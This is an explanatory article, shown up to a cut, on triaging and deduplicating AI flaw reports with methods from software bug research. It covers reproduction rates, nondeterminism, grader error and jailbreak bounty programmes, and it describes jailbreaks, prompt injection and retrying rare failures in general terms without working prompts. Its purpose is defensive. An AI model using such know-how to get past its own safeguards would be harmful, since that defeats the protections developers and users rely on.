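# Deduplicating and Triaging Reports of AI Model Flaws with Methods from Software Bug Research

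## Bug reports, AI flaw reports and the work of triage

A bug report is a written account of a software fault. Developers, testers and ordinary users write them, and the project keeps them in a bug tracker, a database of reported faults and what people did about each one. Triage is the first step in handling a new report, when somebody decides whether it is valid, whether it repeats an older one, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Software engineers have studied triage for well over a decade and have tried to automate most of it.

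Companies that build AI models now also have many reports to sort, from people who say that a chatbot gave dangerous instructions or leaked private data. How much the methods of software bug triage can help depends on how closely a misbehaving model resembles a broken program, and in some respects the resemblance is poor.

### One software bug, from report to fix

*Learning Software Bug Reports* (Long, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 204 studies that apply machine learning to bug reports. It describes a typical report as having a title, a priority and severity, a status (such as "resolved" or "reopened"), an assignee responsible for the fix, and a free-text description with steps to reproduce the fault.

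Suppose a photo editor crashes whenever someone opens a file with an accented letter in its name. A user who notices this files a bug report with the program's version, the steps that lead to the crash, and the stack trace, which is the list of functions that were running when the program stopped.

A triager installs the same version, follows the steps and sees the program crash, so the report is valid. If the program had not crashed, the triager would have asked for more detail or closed the report. The triager then searches the tracker for duplicates. Someone may have complained last week that the editor "dies on my French holiday folder", which shares almost no words with the new report, but if both stack traces end in the same function, the triager can link the reports and close one as a duplicate. Next, the triager rates the severity as high because the crash destroys unsaved work, though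 the priority (how soon anyone should look at it) may still be low if few people use such file names. The stack trace points to the file-loading code, so the triager assigns the report to the owner of that code. The owner fixes the faulty line, adds a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and marks the report resolved.

None of these steps is hard for a single report, but the volume of reports makes them difficult. Long and colleagues report that PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, received 8,352 new issues in 2023, 44 times the number in 2016. Reporters also write in free text, with very different levels of skill, which is why so much of the research is about getting machines to read it.

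### One model flaw, through the same steps

Suppose a tester presents a request as fiction and gets a chatbot to give an answer its developer forbids. This is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. The tester sends in the prompt, the answer and a screen recording.

If the triager pastes in the prompt and the model refuses, that is only weak evidence against the report, whereas a failed attempt in the photo editor's case would have been fairly strong evidence. A language model normally writes by computing probabilities for the next word or piece of a word and drawing one at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal now and a full answer a minute later. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when an attempt fails, Google's own staff cannot know whether they are doing something wrong, whether the report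 is mistaken, or whether the fault appears about once in a hundred tries. Even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes did not settle the question.

Factors other than chance also make flaws hard to reproduce. Models in the same family respond differently to the same query. The answer also depends on the earlier turns of the conversation and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input. Developers keep adjusting their models too, and Brown and Jaycox note that an issue can vanish and come back as the tuning changes. A triager who sees a refusal on Thursday may be testing a different model from the one the reporter used on Monday, with no visible version number to show the change.

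Checking for duplicates is even harder. Suppose a second tester submits a prompt that makes the same forbidden request in the form of a poem. There is no stack trace to compare, and it is unclear whether "the same flaw" should mean the same wording, the same trick, or the same gap in the model's training. Google's reward programme, which pays whoever reports a bug first, excludes jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox say this is partly because it is difficult to deduplicate them and to write fair rules for doing so. They add that a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks.

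Severity is hard to rate because a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, so the harm lies in what that person might do next. It is also hard to decide who should be assigned the report, because the behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than a faulty line of code. A developer could retrain the model, change the system prompt, or adjust a safeguard classifier (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs), and each of these may belong to a different team.

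OpenAI took the strong version of this view on its programme page at Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for other organisations, where it said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." That seems too strong as a general rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, dispute a similar claim by Google, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a jailbreak report can lead to a definite repair for a class of prompts, though nobody can tell from source code exactly which prompts belong to that class.

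In the first year, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which is reassuring because it roughly matches the rate across Google's whole reward programme. But jailbreaks were out of scope, so the figure mostly covers the reports most similar to ordinary security bugs.

### Flaw, incident, hazard and vulnerability

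"Bug" is a poor word for much of this, and people in the field have settled on "flaw". The main source is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors from machine learning, security, law and policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on it for four definitions.

- A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system.
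- An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations.
- A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use this word.
- A *vulnerability* is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals use this word, for security threats in software.

"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition but are used by different people. In practice, people use "vulnerability" when they have an attacker in mind. A chatbot that misstates drug doses to parents is a hazard, one that an outsider can trick into revealing another user's files has a vulnerability, and a child receiving the wrong dose is an incident. "Flaw" covers all three, with or without malice and before or after any harm.

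Because the first definition includes the phrase "implicit policy", it covers behaviour that no written rule forbids. This is sensible for systems that people use in ways their makers never foresaw. It also means that the validity check can turn into an argument about what the model ought to do, whereas the owner of the photo editor only had to agree that programs should not crash. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior".

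The 2025 paper also proposed a standard flaw report. Longpre and Appel list its contents in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help recipients set priorities. Most of these come directly from software security. The main addition is that reporters of flaws in a model's outputs should say how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. The paper also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone it concerns, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in another's.

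### What the existing forms collect

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI runs two of them, and Anthropic and Google run one each. The other eight are systems run by security bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University and the US agency CISA, public incident databases, Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN, and an OECD entry that is a reporting framework rather than an open form.

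The 12 systems differ widely. The shortest form, OpenAI's at Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, 4 of them compulsory. The longest, for the MITRE Corporation's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. CISA's has the most compulsory fields, 18 to 20. Three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, nine offer a path to public disclosure, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. The number of fields is a rough guide to how much a form covers. By the survey's count, OpenAI's 7-field form covers 11 kinds of information, while its separate form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields and covers 8.

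For triage, the information missing from the forms matters more than their length. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location, since local law may apply. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. If a triager can't reproduce a flaw and doesn't know the version or means of access, they can't tell whether the report was wrong or they tested a different setup.

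Recipients also said they need to know whether a reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, because that changes how fast they must act. Only CERT's and Google's forms collect this information.

Alongside the survey, the researchers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from incident databases, security coordinators, bounty platforms and similar bodies, mostly in North America and Europe. People who submit reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted long ones. Security researchers warned that reports with minor variations in the prompt or output could flood a shared system. They suggested matching reports by meaning, because exact matching would miss these near-duplicates.

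The survey compared forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some of it is out of date. Anthropic (2026) closed the disclosure programme behind its form in May 2026 and moved reporters to a new one. The survey team also built a competing form, which ranks first on the team's own count of the kinds of information covered (22, against 21 for the OECD framework). The missing-version finding does not depend on that count.

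### FLARE-AI's form and its routing

The competing form is FLARE-AI, an open-source website that accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the third question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which of four types the report falls under (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which later questions appear. The form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory.

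The result is a structured file that software can read. Once the reporter has named the affected model, the site proposes sending the report to the developer, security coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them and submits once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that warning a dozen organisations without the site could take a day or more of form-filling. When the site launched in July 2026, however, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of addressees.

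Nobody has yet measured FLARE-AI's effect on triage. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future work, along with its effects on reporting rates and coordination. Security researchers did try early prototypes on real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to design changes. The effect on duplicates will probably be mixed. Each report carries a unique identifier, so two recipients could recognise copies of one submission. But two people who find the same flaw independently will still produce two identifiers, and easier reporting should make this more common.

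### Which developers take jailbreak reports

Many of the flaws that are hardest to triage never enter a developer's main reporting programme. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the safety-testing organisation FAR.AI, found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers offering any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both submit such reports themselves and want better treatment, but the programme pages mostly support their finding.

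OpenAI runs three programmes. OpenAI (2026) opened the first, a public Safety Bug Bounty, in March. It covers flaws such as prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's AI agent. A prompt injection must work in at least half of attempts to qualify. Jailbreaks are excluded and belong to a private programme, which OpenAI (2026) made permanent in July. It pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many different harmful requests) against OpenAI's biological safeguards, and researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The third programme covers conventional security bugs. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that this programme has paid extra for high-quality reports since November, and that OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug and shows when an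 attacker can exploit it. A researcher would struggle to supply one for a fault that appears once in a hundred tries.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for biology. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its safeguard classifiers, again by application and under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model is more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone may use it without an agreement, though it pays nothing.

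The other large developers keep jailbreaks out of their reward programmes.

- Google excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues when it relaunched its AI programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It points people to the feedback buttons inside its products. That could solve one problem, since a product can attach the model and context automatically. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no acknowledgement and no place to describe the method behind a response.
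- Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no bounty at all, in the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave still list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.
- xAI, now SpaceXAI, directs jailbreak reports to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025 and got an automated reply.

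A reporter can also go to an outside buyer. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails.

The non-disclosure agreements also make it harder to deduplicate reports across companies. If one jailbreak works on two companies' models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a researcher bound by such an agreement may tell the second company. Each company then triages its own copy of the report, or never receives one.

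### Precision, recall and agreement

In the studies that Long and colleagues reviewed, researchers usually scored triage by precision, recall, accuracy and F1-score. Suppose a tool labels each of 100 reports "duplicate" or "new", and 20 of them repeat earlier reports.

| | Tool: duplicate | Tool: new | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a duplicate | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Really new | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

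*Precision* is the share of the tool's "duplicate" labels that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of real duplicates that the tool catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. When precision is low, new flaws get closed as repeats and may go unfixed, while low recall only makes people do the same work twice. The F1-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.67.

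*Accuracy*, the share of all labels that are right, is 85% in this example. That is only five percentage points higher than the score of a tool that labeled every report "new", which would be right 80% of the time but catch no duplicates.

Many duplicate finders suggest a ranked list of earlier reports and leave the decision to a person. Researchers evaluate these tools by *recall at k*, the share of duplicate reports for which the true match appears among the first k suggestions.

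All of this assumes that somebody knows which reports are really duplicates. Often the only authority is a person's judgement, and then it helps to know how well two people agree. Let the rows of the table be one triager's labels and the columns a second triager's. They agree on 85 reports of 100. But both say "new" most of the time, so they would agree often even if they labelled at random. The first says "duplicate" for 20% of reports and the second for 25%, so by luck alone both would say "duplicate" 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time and both "new" 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, which makes 65% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the part of the remaining room that they actually fill:

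κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A second triager who labeled every report "new" would agree with the first on 80 reports, but their kappa would be 0. If two experts have a kappa of only 0.57 on which jailbreak reports are duplicates, the same tool's measured precision could be quite different depending on which expert's labels are used.

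## Reproducing a failure that happens only some of the time

When a triager follows the steps in a software bug report and the failure doesn't occur, chance is rarely the reason. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) covers 188,319 reports from six projects, including Firefox, Eclipse and one company's mobile apps. Developers had at some point marked 17% of the reports as non-reproducible, with shares ranging from 4% at the company to 28% at Firefox.

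The team read 1,643 of these reports to find out what had gone wrong. In 45% of cases, another fix had apparently already removed the bug. Another 24% were due to a different environment, such as a browser extension on the reporter's machine, 14% to missing information, and 12% to a disagreement about what the program was supposed to do. Only 3% involved behaviour that came and went unpredictably.

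All of these causes have counterparts in AI models, but model output is partly random, so chance must account for far more than 3% of failed reproductions of model flaws.

Failure to reproduce a flaw is also a poor reason to close a report. Erfani Joorabchi and her co-authors recall that Facebook once rejected a report for lack of detail, though the bug let anyone post on other users' walls.

### Flaky tests

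Most research on intermittent failures in software concerns automated tests. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined 201 code changes that probably fixed such tests and identified the cause in 161. In 74 cases the test did not wait properly for something slow, such as a server starting up. In 32, parallel parts of a program interfered with each other, and in 19 the result depended on the order of the tests. Only 4 came from random numbers. Flakiness in ordinary software is therefore mostly a timing problem that a developer can remove.

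At the time, Google reran a failing test ten times on the same code and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. This rule would work badly for model flaws, because a jailbreak that works 80% of the time has an 89% chance of meeting at least one refusal in ten attempts and so being labeled flaky. The rule can let real bugs go unfixed in software too, since developers tend to ignore flaky tests. About a quarter of the flaky-test fixes that Luo and colleagues studied changed the program rather than just the test, and nearly all of those repaired a real bug.

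Facebook's engineers later stopped labeling tests as simply flaky or not flaky. *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) explains that they looked for large tests with no flakiness and found none, so they began to estimate how flaky each one was. For each test, their statistical model estimates the probability that something is really wrong, either in the code or in the services it relies on, and the probability that the test fails when nothing is wrong. The second probability is the flakiness score. Retries help to separate the two. A test that fails on every retry for a day and then passes again probably failed because of a real fault, while one that fails and passes a minute later is flaky. The model produces a range of plausible scores, which is wide when there are few results.

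Triagers of model flaws also need an estimate of how often a failure occurs, with a margin of error, and a way to tell whether a different result comes from chance or from a change in conditions. Facebook's engineers trust a test that passes and retry one that fails, but someone checking a jailbreak should retry when the model refuses and trust a confirmed success.

Programs that behave randomly can still be tested reliably. *Probabilistic programs* draw random numbers on purpose, so testers check the statistical properties of their output instead of expecting an exact value. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026), only 6 of 123 such tests were flaky in practice.

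### Turning off the randomness

A triager can try to make the model deterministic by setting its *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model repeat its answer to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a large open-weight Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

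The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. The answer therefore depends partly on how busy the server is. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched.

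Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, does not help with this, because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Other sources of variation remain even when the server is handling no other requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces some of it to caching, in which a server reuses calculations stored from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics chips also matter, especially for reasoning models, because one early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought.

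Developers can serve models deterministically, but this is slower. Thinking Machines Lab's test workload took 42 seconds with deterministic serving instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing determinism can cut a server's output by 56%, because every other request in the batch must also be processed the slower way. Most commercial services don't offer deterministic serving, and *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

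Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had another model label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests received different labels across the five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. These percentages may not hold for a leading model asked about weapons, because the tested models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), the requests were plain rather than jailbreaks, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable kind. Some of the differences in labels also came from the labeling model rather than the tested models.

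Even a deterministic copy of the model would have limited use for deciding whether a report is valid. A prompt that triggers the failure 30% of the time at normal settings might trigger it always or never at temperature zero, and neither result matches what users experience.

### The reproduction rate

When a failure happens only some of the time, the triager has to measure its *reproduction rate*, the share of repeated attempts, under stated conditions, in which the reported behaviour occurs. The conditions are the model and its version, the system prompt, the sampling settings (such as temperature), the tools the model can use and the exact wording, including earlier turns of the conversation. A result such as "6 times out of 10" means little unless the report states these conditions.

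Suppose each attempt reproduces the failure with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure occurs 5% of the time, ten attempts will all miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The triager needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| True rate | Chance that 10 attempts all miss | Attempts for a 95% chance of one hit |
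|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If none of *n* attempts reproduces the failure, the same formula gives an upper bound on its rate. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. After ten such attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

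No triage team will make 300 attempts to reproduce every report. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) does the same calculation for a quantum computing library and finds that even 1,000 reruns have less than a 10% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. It recommends a few reruns for routine checks and many more before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. A triage team could similarly make ten attempts for every report and several hundred only when the possible harm is severe.

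The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2025) found that flaky tests often fail together because they share a root cause. Ten attempts in one minute from one account may likewise hit the same server and cached calculations. Spreading attempts over time and several accounts is safer.

Counting hits also helps detect a silent model update. Suppose a reporter gets 6 hits in 10 attempts on Monday and a triager gets none in 10 on Thursday. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of all six hits falling in the reporter's ten attempts would be about 0.5%, so something has almost certainly changed, though not necessarily the model's weights. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. If the reporter had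 gotten only one hit in ten, the triager's ten attempts without a hit would be no evidence of a change, since a single hit is equally likely to fall in either set of ten. To detect a change in a rare failure, the developer would have to rerun the prompt many times on a saved copy of the older version.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half of the time but does not say over how many attempts, and that number strongly affects whether an injection passes. The table compares requiring five successes in ten attempts with requiring 50 in 100.

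| True rate | Passes with 10 attempts | Passes with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten attempts, more than a third of the hijacks that work 40% of the time would pass, and about one in six of those that work 60% of the time would fail. Reporters can also improve their odds by running several batches and submitting the best. With three batches of ten, a hijack that works 40% of the time has about a 75% chance of meeting the pass mark. A triager can prevent this by asking for a log of every attempt or by running a fresh batch.

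With a high threshold, a few attempts are enough to confirm a flaw or check a repair. If the hijack still worked half of the time after a patch, five attempts in a row would all fail only 3% of the time. But 50% is much too high as a measure of danger. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page might reach 10,000 agents, and would hijack 500 of them at a success rate of 5%. The rule makes more sense as a limit on OpenAI's workload, which leaves open how unreliability should affect a severity score.

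### Correcting for the grader

Somebody has to decide whether each output really shows the reported behaviour. With hundreds of outputs this grader is usually another model, and graders make mistakes, which FAR.AI has measured for jailbreaks. If *f* is the share of harmless outputs that the grader wrongly flags and *m* is the share of real hits that it misses, then

observed rate = true rate × (1 − *m*) + (1 − true rate) × *f*

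and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*).

Suppose the grader flags 30% of outputs, with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 30%. The true failure rate is (0.30 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02 − 0.30), or about 41%. Because the grader misses so many failures, the flagged rate is more than a quarter below the true rate.

At low rates, the same grader overestimates the true rate instead. If it flags 3% of outputs, the true rate is only about 1.5%, and if it flags 2%, the true rate may be zero. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the grader would flag about 21 of every 1,000 outputs, and on average fewer than one of those would be real. A person should therefore read the flagged outputs whenever the rate is low, and there will be few of them to read.

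The formula needs accurate error rates, which someone has to measure by labelling a sample of outputs by hand. Using another grader's error rates would be risky, because graders can differ substantially. Larsen had two models grade the same 35,005 responses. One labelled 1,955 as full compliance and the other 2,915, but both gave that label to only 1,417. The second grader's compliance rate was therefore about 50% higher. Across all three labels, the graders agreed on 89% of responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. One grader also gave different labels to identical responses. For one model, 154 requests each produced five identical responses at temperature zero, and the grader's labels for those five differed in 9 cases.

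### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Running one prompt 1,000 times gives an accurate failure rate for that prompt but almost no information about the same request worded differently. Suppose five paraphrases of a request have true failure rates of 80%, 40%, 10%, 0% and 0%, an average of 26%. Running the first one more times will only confirm its 80% rate, not reveal the average.

The uncertainty in the average has two parts. With *k* wordings and *n* attempts at each,

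variance of the estimate = (variance between wordings ÷ *k*) + (variance between samples ÷ (*k* × *n*)).

More attempts at the same wording shrink only the second part. If wordings in general vary as much as these five, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen wording estimate the average with a typical error of about 31 percentage points. Spreading the 100 attempts over 20 wordings reduces that error to about 8 points.

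*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a fuller version of this calculation, which requires that all the wordings measure the same thing. Reworded jailbreaks may not meet this condition, because rewording a prompt may remove the trick that made it work. Paraphrases that keep the trick show how robust it is, while those that drop it show only whether the model refuses the plain request, so a triager should not average the two kinds together.

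It is hard to predict whether the prompt or repeated sampling will cause more variation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, the prompt accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%. Grading can also make wording look more important than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared 12 prompt templates on seven models and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. But those were ordinary benchmark questions, whereas a reported jailbreak is a wording that somebody kept because it worked, so most paraphrases of it will probably work less well.

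### The DEF CON exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest whose organisers had to decide how much evidence a flaw report needs. At the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a companion model that filters harmful requests. Participants prepared 200 reports in two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. A panel judged whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the model's published documentation.

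The panel wanted proof of systematic failure, but many participants came from computer security and submitted single prompts that had worked. Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports showed another example of a known problem. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. This attracted so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying for them by the end of the day.

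One security engineer was frustrated first by the demand for more evidence and then by the loss of the small payments. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to build a systematic case, and he earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend organising the programme around systematic flaws while keeping some limited reward for single examples.

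The panel did not set a minimum number of attempts or a minimum failure rate. It had a complete log of every prompt and output, so participants could not submit only their successful attempts and leave out the refusals. Spot checks still found several reports whose claims did not match their data. The reviewers most wanted a way for participants to label outputs by hand, since the automatic scores "proved more confusing than useful."

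They also learned that they had misunderstood their own system. WildGuard was supposed to trigger a fixed refusal when it detected a harmful request. In the contest's set-up, it instead sent the request back to OLMo with instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see this, and any reproduction rate they measured applied only to that set-up. The panel found the discrepancy only by processing the participants' reports.

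The exercise shows that people used to ordinary bug bounties can learn to supply statistical evidence, at least when reviewers are in the room to coach them. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Reviewers would find it hard to give that much attention to thousands of reports sent through a web form.

### Failures too rare to reproduce

A failure that a triager is unlikely to see in 300 attempts may still happen every day. If it occurs once in a million answers and users send ten million relevant prompts a day, about ten people will encounter it daily.

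Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*, which is the reproduction rate for one prompt. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

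The total can be high even if every *p* is small. But a large deployment will also include prompts that are worse than any in the test, and the forecast has to include an estimate of how much worse.

The method starts with a few hundred to 1,000 test prompts and measures each one's elicitation probability, even when it is tiny. For a specific target text, the researchers can calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling until the text appears. They then fit a trend to the ten highest values. When the worst prompt's probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so if the trend holds, the worst prompt in 10,000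 will succeed about 0.2% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimating the risk gives false reassurance, and the new method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts.

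The forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts. Attackers change their prompts in response to the model, so the method probably suits accidental failures better than deliberate attacks. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about 1,000 times the size of the tests, far short of the billions of queries popular models receive.

Attackers also have the advantage of being able to try again. Among the prompts that produced full compliance at least once in Larsen's experiment, the median prompt needed an expected two attempts. That figure leaves out most of the rarer failures, because he collected only 20 responses per prompt from each model. But even a 5% reproduction rate is little protection against someone willing to try 59 times, since the chance of at least one success is then about 95% if the attempts are independent.

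### Shrinking the input that fails

After confirming a flaw, a triager often wants to know which part of a long input causes it. Software developers automate this search with *delta debugging*, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller introduced in the late 1990s. A program cuts the input into pieces and tests each piece alone, then tests the input with each piece removed. Whenever a smaller version still causes the failure, the program keeps that version and starts again. If none does, it cuts the input into finer pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear.

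For example, the photo editor that crashes on accented letters would crash on a file named "Besançon". The reduction program first tries "Besa", which loads normally, and then "nçon", which crashes. It keeps "nçon" and tries "nç", which also crashes. It then tries "n", which loads, and "ç", which crashes, so five tests have reduced the name from eight letters to one.

Each step relies on the test result being correct. Suppose the full conversation makes a language model fail 30% of the time. The triager removes half of it, tries once and gets normal behaviour. This would happen 70% of the time even if the removed half was irrelevant, so a single attempt would usually mislead the triager. If the search involves 20 such decisions and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. To raise the overall chance to 95%, the triager would need up to 17 attempts per decision,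 or 340 in all, although each round can stop as soon as the failure appears.

That calculation assumes that removing an essential part reduces the failure rate to zero. Often the removal will only lower the rate, say from 30% to 10%, and then a single failure no longer shows that the part was unnecessary. The triager has to choose a threshold and test whether the failure still happens at least that often. Telling 30% from 10% with about a 5% chance of error in each direction takes roughly 40 attempts per decision, so 20 decisions would take about 800.

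Noise also biases the final result, because a search that keeps the shortened version with the most failures will tend to keep one that failed unusually often by chance. Its measured failure rate will then be too high. The triager should run the final version again with fresh attempts and record the new rate beside the original prompt's rate. A short prompt that fails 10% of the time may be easier to study than a long one that fails 30% of the time, but it is a worse test of whether a repair has worked.

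## What makes two reports the same flaw

A triager who closes a report as a duplicate is claiming that two reports describe one fault. In software, a developer can usually check this later by changing the code and seeing whether both failures stop or only one does. The same check gives much less clear results for a language model. The developer still needs to define what counts as the same flaw, because the definition determines how many flaws the developer counts, which reports get closed and who gets paid.

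### Five possible criteria

Two reports about the photo editor could match in five ways.

- *Same text*: both reports use nearly the same words.
- *Same symptom*: in both, the editor crashes when someone opens a file.
- *Same trigger*: in both, the file's name contains an accented letter.
- *Same cause*: both failures come from one mistake in the file-loading code.
- *Same fix*: one change to the code ends both failures.

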